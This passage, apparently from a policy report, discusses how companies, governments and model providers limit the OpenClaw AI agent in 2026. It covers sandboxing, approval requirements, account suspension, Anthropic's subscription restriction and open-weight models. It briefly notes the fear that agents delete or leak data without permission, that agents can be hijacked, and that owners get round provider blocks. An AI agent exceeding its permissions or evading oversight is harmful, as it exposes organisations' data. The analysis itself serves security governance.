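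Microsoft's later product contradicts Nadella's remark less than it seems to, because the company launched OpenClaw with controls that the version users download lacks. According to Microsoft's account of the project, every software package goes through the company's own signed supply chain. The agent runs in a container that the rest of the system treats as untrusted, and its identity, access tokens and rules are kept outside that container. Administrators decide which services the agent can reach, and existing company rules about confidential documents apply before it sends anything. Customers get these controls ready-made, and they are roughly the measures that Microsoft's security team and IMDA recommend.

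It is less clear how much the agent may do without asking. Runtime's *How Microsoft took on the OpenClaw fad* reported that users would have to approve every action that changes something. Microsoft's announcement stated only that sensitive actions "can require" a person's approval. Requiring approval for every change would be safer, but the agent then couldn't get much done overnight, and Autopilot's main feature is that it works without its user.

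In May, thousands of Microsoft employees were testing ClawPilot on desktop computers, although the company's security team still advised against running OpenClaw on an ordinary workstation. GeekWire calls ClawPilot "OpenClaw-based", but Microsoft later described it as inspired by OpenClaw. If it shared little of OpenClaw's code, the advice may not have applied to it directly, though a desktop agent with similar access has many of the same problems.

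Critics thought the business case had become stronger than the security concerns. In *Satya Nadella Called OpenClaw a 'Virus.'*, Barry quotes Zbyněk Sopuch of the data security company Safetica, who said competitive pressure "will almost always win in the end". Barry also discusses internal plans, first reported by 404 Media, that labelled the first phase of Scout's launch "Make people addicted". Sopuch pointed out that the more people use an agent, the more data is at risk. Employers that buy a safer version are therefore still dealing with a supplier that has a strong interest in their staff using the agent as much as possible.

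Organisations that run OpenClaw themselves may benefit too. Microsoft said it was contributing a feature that checks whether an installation meets the organisation's security rules and produces a result auditors can use. The check can show that the settings match the rules, but someone still has to write good rules. Microsoft (2026) also promotes a Windows sandbox for always-on agents, based on the same design that isolates its GitHub coding agent.

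### China's restrictions and subsidies

In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, telling them not to run it on office computers. This went further than most official statements about OpenClaw, which only gave advice. The government was worried that agents might delete or leak data without permission, and about how much energy they use.

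At about the same time, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced subsidies and other support for businesses that build on OpenClaw. The Chinese technology companies Tencent and Z.ai had announced services based on it, and developers had adapted it to Chinese models and messaging apps.

These policies can coexist, because the central government was protecting offices that hold state and financial records, while the local governments wanted new businesses and jobs. But together they give the most protection to organisations that already have security departments. A small company that adopts an agent because of a subsidy probably has less security expertise than a bank. Local governments could reduce this problem by subsidising only agents that run in a sandbox with their own accounts, which would let them influence companies that the restriction doesn't cover.

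Office restrictions have the same weakness as company bans. An official can photograph a document and send it to an agent at home, and a bank may share customer records with a contractor the rules don't cover. The affected offices also lose whatever time a well-isolated agent would have saved them.

A ban on possession would be much harder to enforce. GitHub hosts tens of thousands of forks of OpenClaw, and people can pass copies to each other without GitHub. Blocking the official download would stop many beginners, but it would also cut existing users off from security fixes.

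### Official warnings elsewhere

Most other governments that addressed OpenClaw gave advice. In February the Dutch data protection authority warned people not to use OpenClaw and similar experimental agents on systems that hold sensitive data. The OECD also mentions government warnings in South Korea, where the large technology companies had already imposed their own bans.

Singapore's guidance is voluntary. IMDA lists practices that users "can consider adopting" and presents the document as a case study in applying the country's framework for AI agents. It advises against using the open-source version in critical systems but doesn't forbid it, and the document's tone is friendly to experiments. IMDA mainly asks people to accept the risks of a powerful agent deliberately, rather than because they overlooked a default setting.

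Advice places little burden on users and can change quickly, which suits software that gets a new version every few days. But users can ignore it, and it mostly reaches people who read security guidance, who are already more careful than average.

But a warning can matter legally even when it creates no new rule. A company in the Netherlands that lets an agent leak customers' details may have broken existing data protection law, which the authority can enforce with fines. After a public warning, the company would find it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Employers can also copy official advice into staff policies and contracts, which makes it binding on the people who sign them.

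Later rules mainly target companies that sell agents. The EU's reporting duties have applied to manufacturers since September, and TechSpot reported in November that Australia was planning a law to hold AI companies responsible when their agents cause harm. Such laws give a company like Microsoft a reason to limit its agents, but they have less influence on someone who downloads a free framework, changes it and runs it at home.

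### How a model provider can limit an agent

OpenClaw can't do much without a model. Each time its gateway calls a model run by a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, the gateway has to identify an account, so the provider can charge for the request, slow it down or refuse it. The provider can also suspend an account if it detects fraud or other misuse. Neither OpenClaw's maintainers nor its licence can prevent this.

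These controls reach people whom the maintainers can't. If gateways included their version number in each request, a provider could warn owners who were running a version with a serious flaw, or refuse to serve them until they updated. Either step would reach owners who never read security news. An attacker could still connect to the old gateway and take the stored keys, however. Owners could also remove or falsify the version number, although few honest ones would have a reason to.

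A provider also sees only part of what is happening. It receives, for example, the text of an invoice and the model's tool call to rename a file, but it can't tell whether the gateway runs in a sandbox or whether the person sending messages is the owner. It may cut off a researcher testing an agent's defences or miss an attack that looks like ordinary office work. Stricter monitoring would catch more misuse, but it would also interrupt more legitimate work and reduce privacy.

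Owners can get round a block by opening another account or choosing a different provider, and OpenClaw makes it easy to change models. Some people have modified programs to look like a provider's official app. The provider can close their accounts, which is a serious penalty for anyone whose business depends on the agent. Because owners can switch providers, a block works best if several providers agree on it, but an agreement among competitors to refuse a popular free product would create other problems.

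### Anthropic's limit on subscriptions

Price was the most important control a provider used against OpenClaw in 2026. Many owners had connected it to a fixed-price monthly Claude subscription. In April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their normal allowance with OpenClaw and other outside frameworks, though they could still use Claude in these programs by paying separately for usage.

Anthropic said it hadn't designed subscriptions for the way these programs use its models, and that it had to manage limited computing capacity. An agent's constant use could also make a subscription unprofitable. As a hypothetical example, suppose a subscription costs $100 a month and each request costs the provider five cents. A person who sends 40 requests on each of 22 working days costs the provider $44, leaving it $56. An agent that checks for new email every ten minutes, day and night, sends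 4,320 requests in a 30-day month and costs the provider $216, which is $116 more than the subscription price.

Subscriptions have usage limits, which cap such losses. But a provider can set a generous limit if it expects most people to stay well below it, and an agent that runs around the clock can use the whole allowance every month. The provider then has to raise the price or lower the limit for everyone, or treat agents differently.

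Critics thought Anthropic was protecting its own products. Steinberger complained that the company had copied popular features into its closed product and then locked out open source. The restriction came less than two months after Anthropic matched two of OpenClaw's selling points, which gives the complaint some support. But Steinberger worked for OpenAI by then, and OpenAI gains when OpenClaw users leave Claude, so he isn't a neutral critic.

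Both explanations can be true. If capacity had been the only concern, Anthropic could have applied one limit to all use of a subscription, whichever program sent the requests. Its best answer is that some programs use more computing than others to do the same job. Anthropic can design its own agent to reuse text that the model has already processed, which takes much less computing than processing it again, but it can't make outside developers do the same. That would justify charging inefficient programs more, but it is a weaker reason for treating every outside framework alike.

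The restriction had little to do with safety, and it affected careful owners who used a sandbox as much as careless ones who didn't. It may have made some agents easier to hijack. In the tests by Shan and colleagues, OpenClaw blocked far fewer risky tasks with two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, than with Claude Opus 4.6. Later models may do better, but an owner who switched from Claude to either of those two to save money would have lost a good deal of protection.

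Claude subscriptions and OpenClaw were not fully separated by the end of August. OpenClaw 2.0 looks for an existing Claude subscription during setup, so its developers evidently expected subscribers to have some way of using one. Anthropic can change the terms whenever it needs capacity or revises its own products, so an owner who relies on an agent for daily work should set up a second model and test it before it's needed.

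### When owners run the model themselves

A provider loses most of this control when it publishes a model's weights. Users can then run the model on their own hardware, where the provider sees no requests and has no account to suspend. The provider can't recall the copies and would struggle to discover that someone had broken the licence.

By late 2026, running an agent without an account at any model company no longer required much expertise. For example, someone could install Nvidia's NemoClaw with Nvidia's own open models. That agent would keep working even if Anthropic changed its prices or banned OpenClaw completely.

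The best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by months in late 2026, and many jobs don't need the best model. A fairly small model can read the date and supplier on an invoice. A provider's refusal therefore affects routine office work least, and that is what most people want an agent for. It affects difficult jobs more, such as finding new flaws in software, but only until an open-weight model can do them too.

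The largest open models still need far more memory than an ordinary laptop has, so many people use them through companies that rent out computing power. Those companies can suspend customers, just as Anthropic can. But several of them may offer the same model, and a customer who loses one account can switch to another company without changing anything else about the agent. Withdrawing access therefore works only if nearly all the companies that offer the model cooperate.

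Open models also have a safety advantage for honest users, because the contents of their files can stay on hardware they control. A company could run an open model on its own servers, block its agents from contacting any other model, and keep its own record of every request. This would give it more control than it has over an agent that calls Claude or GPT, including the power to switch the model off. Someone running the same model at home could also switch it off, but would have no security staff to notice when that was necessary.
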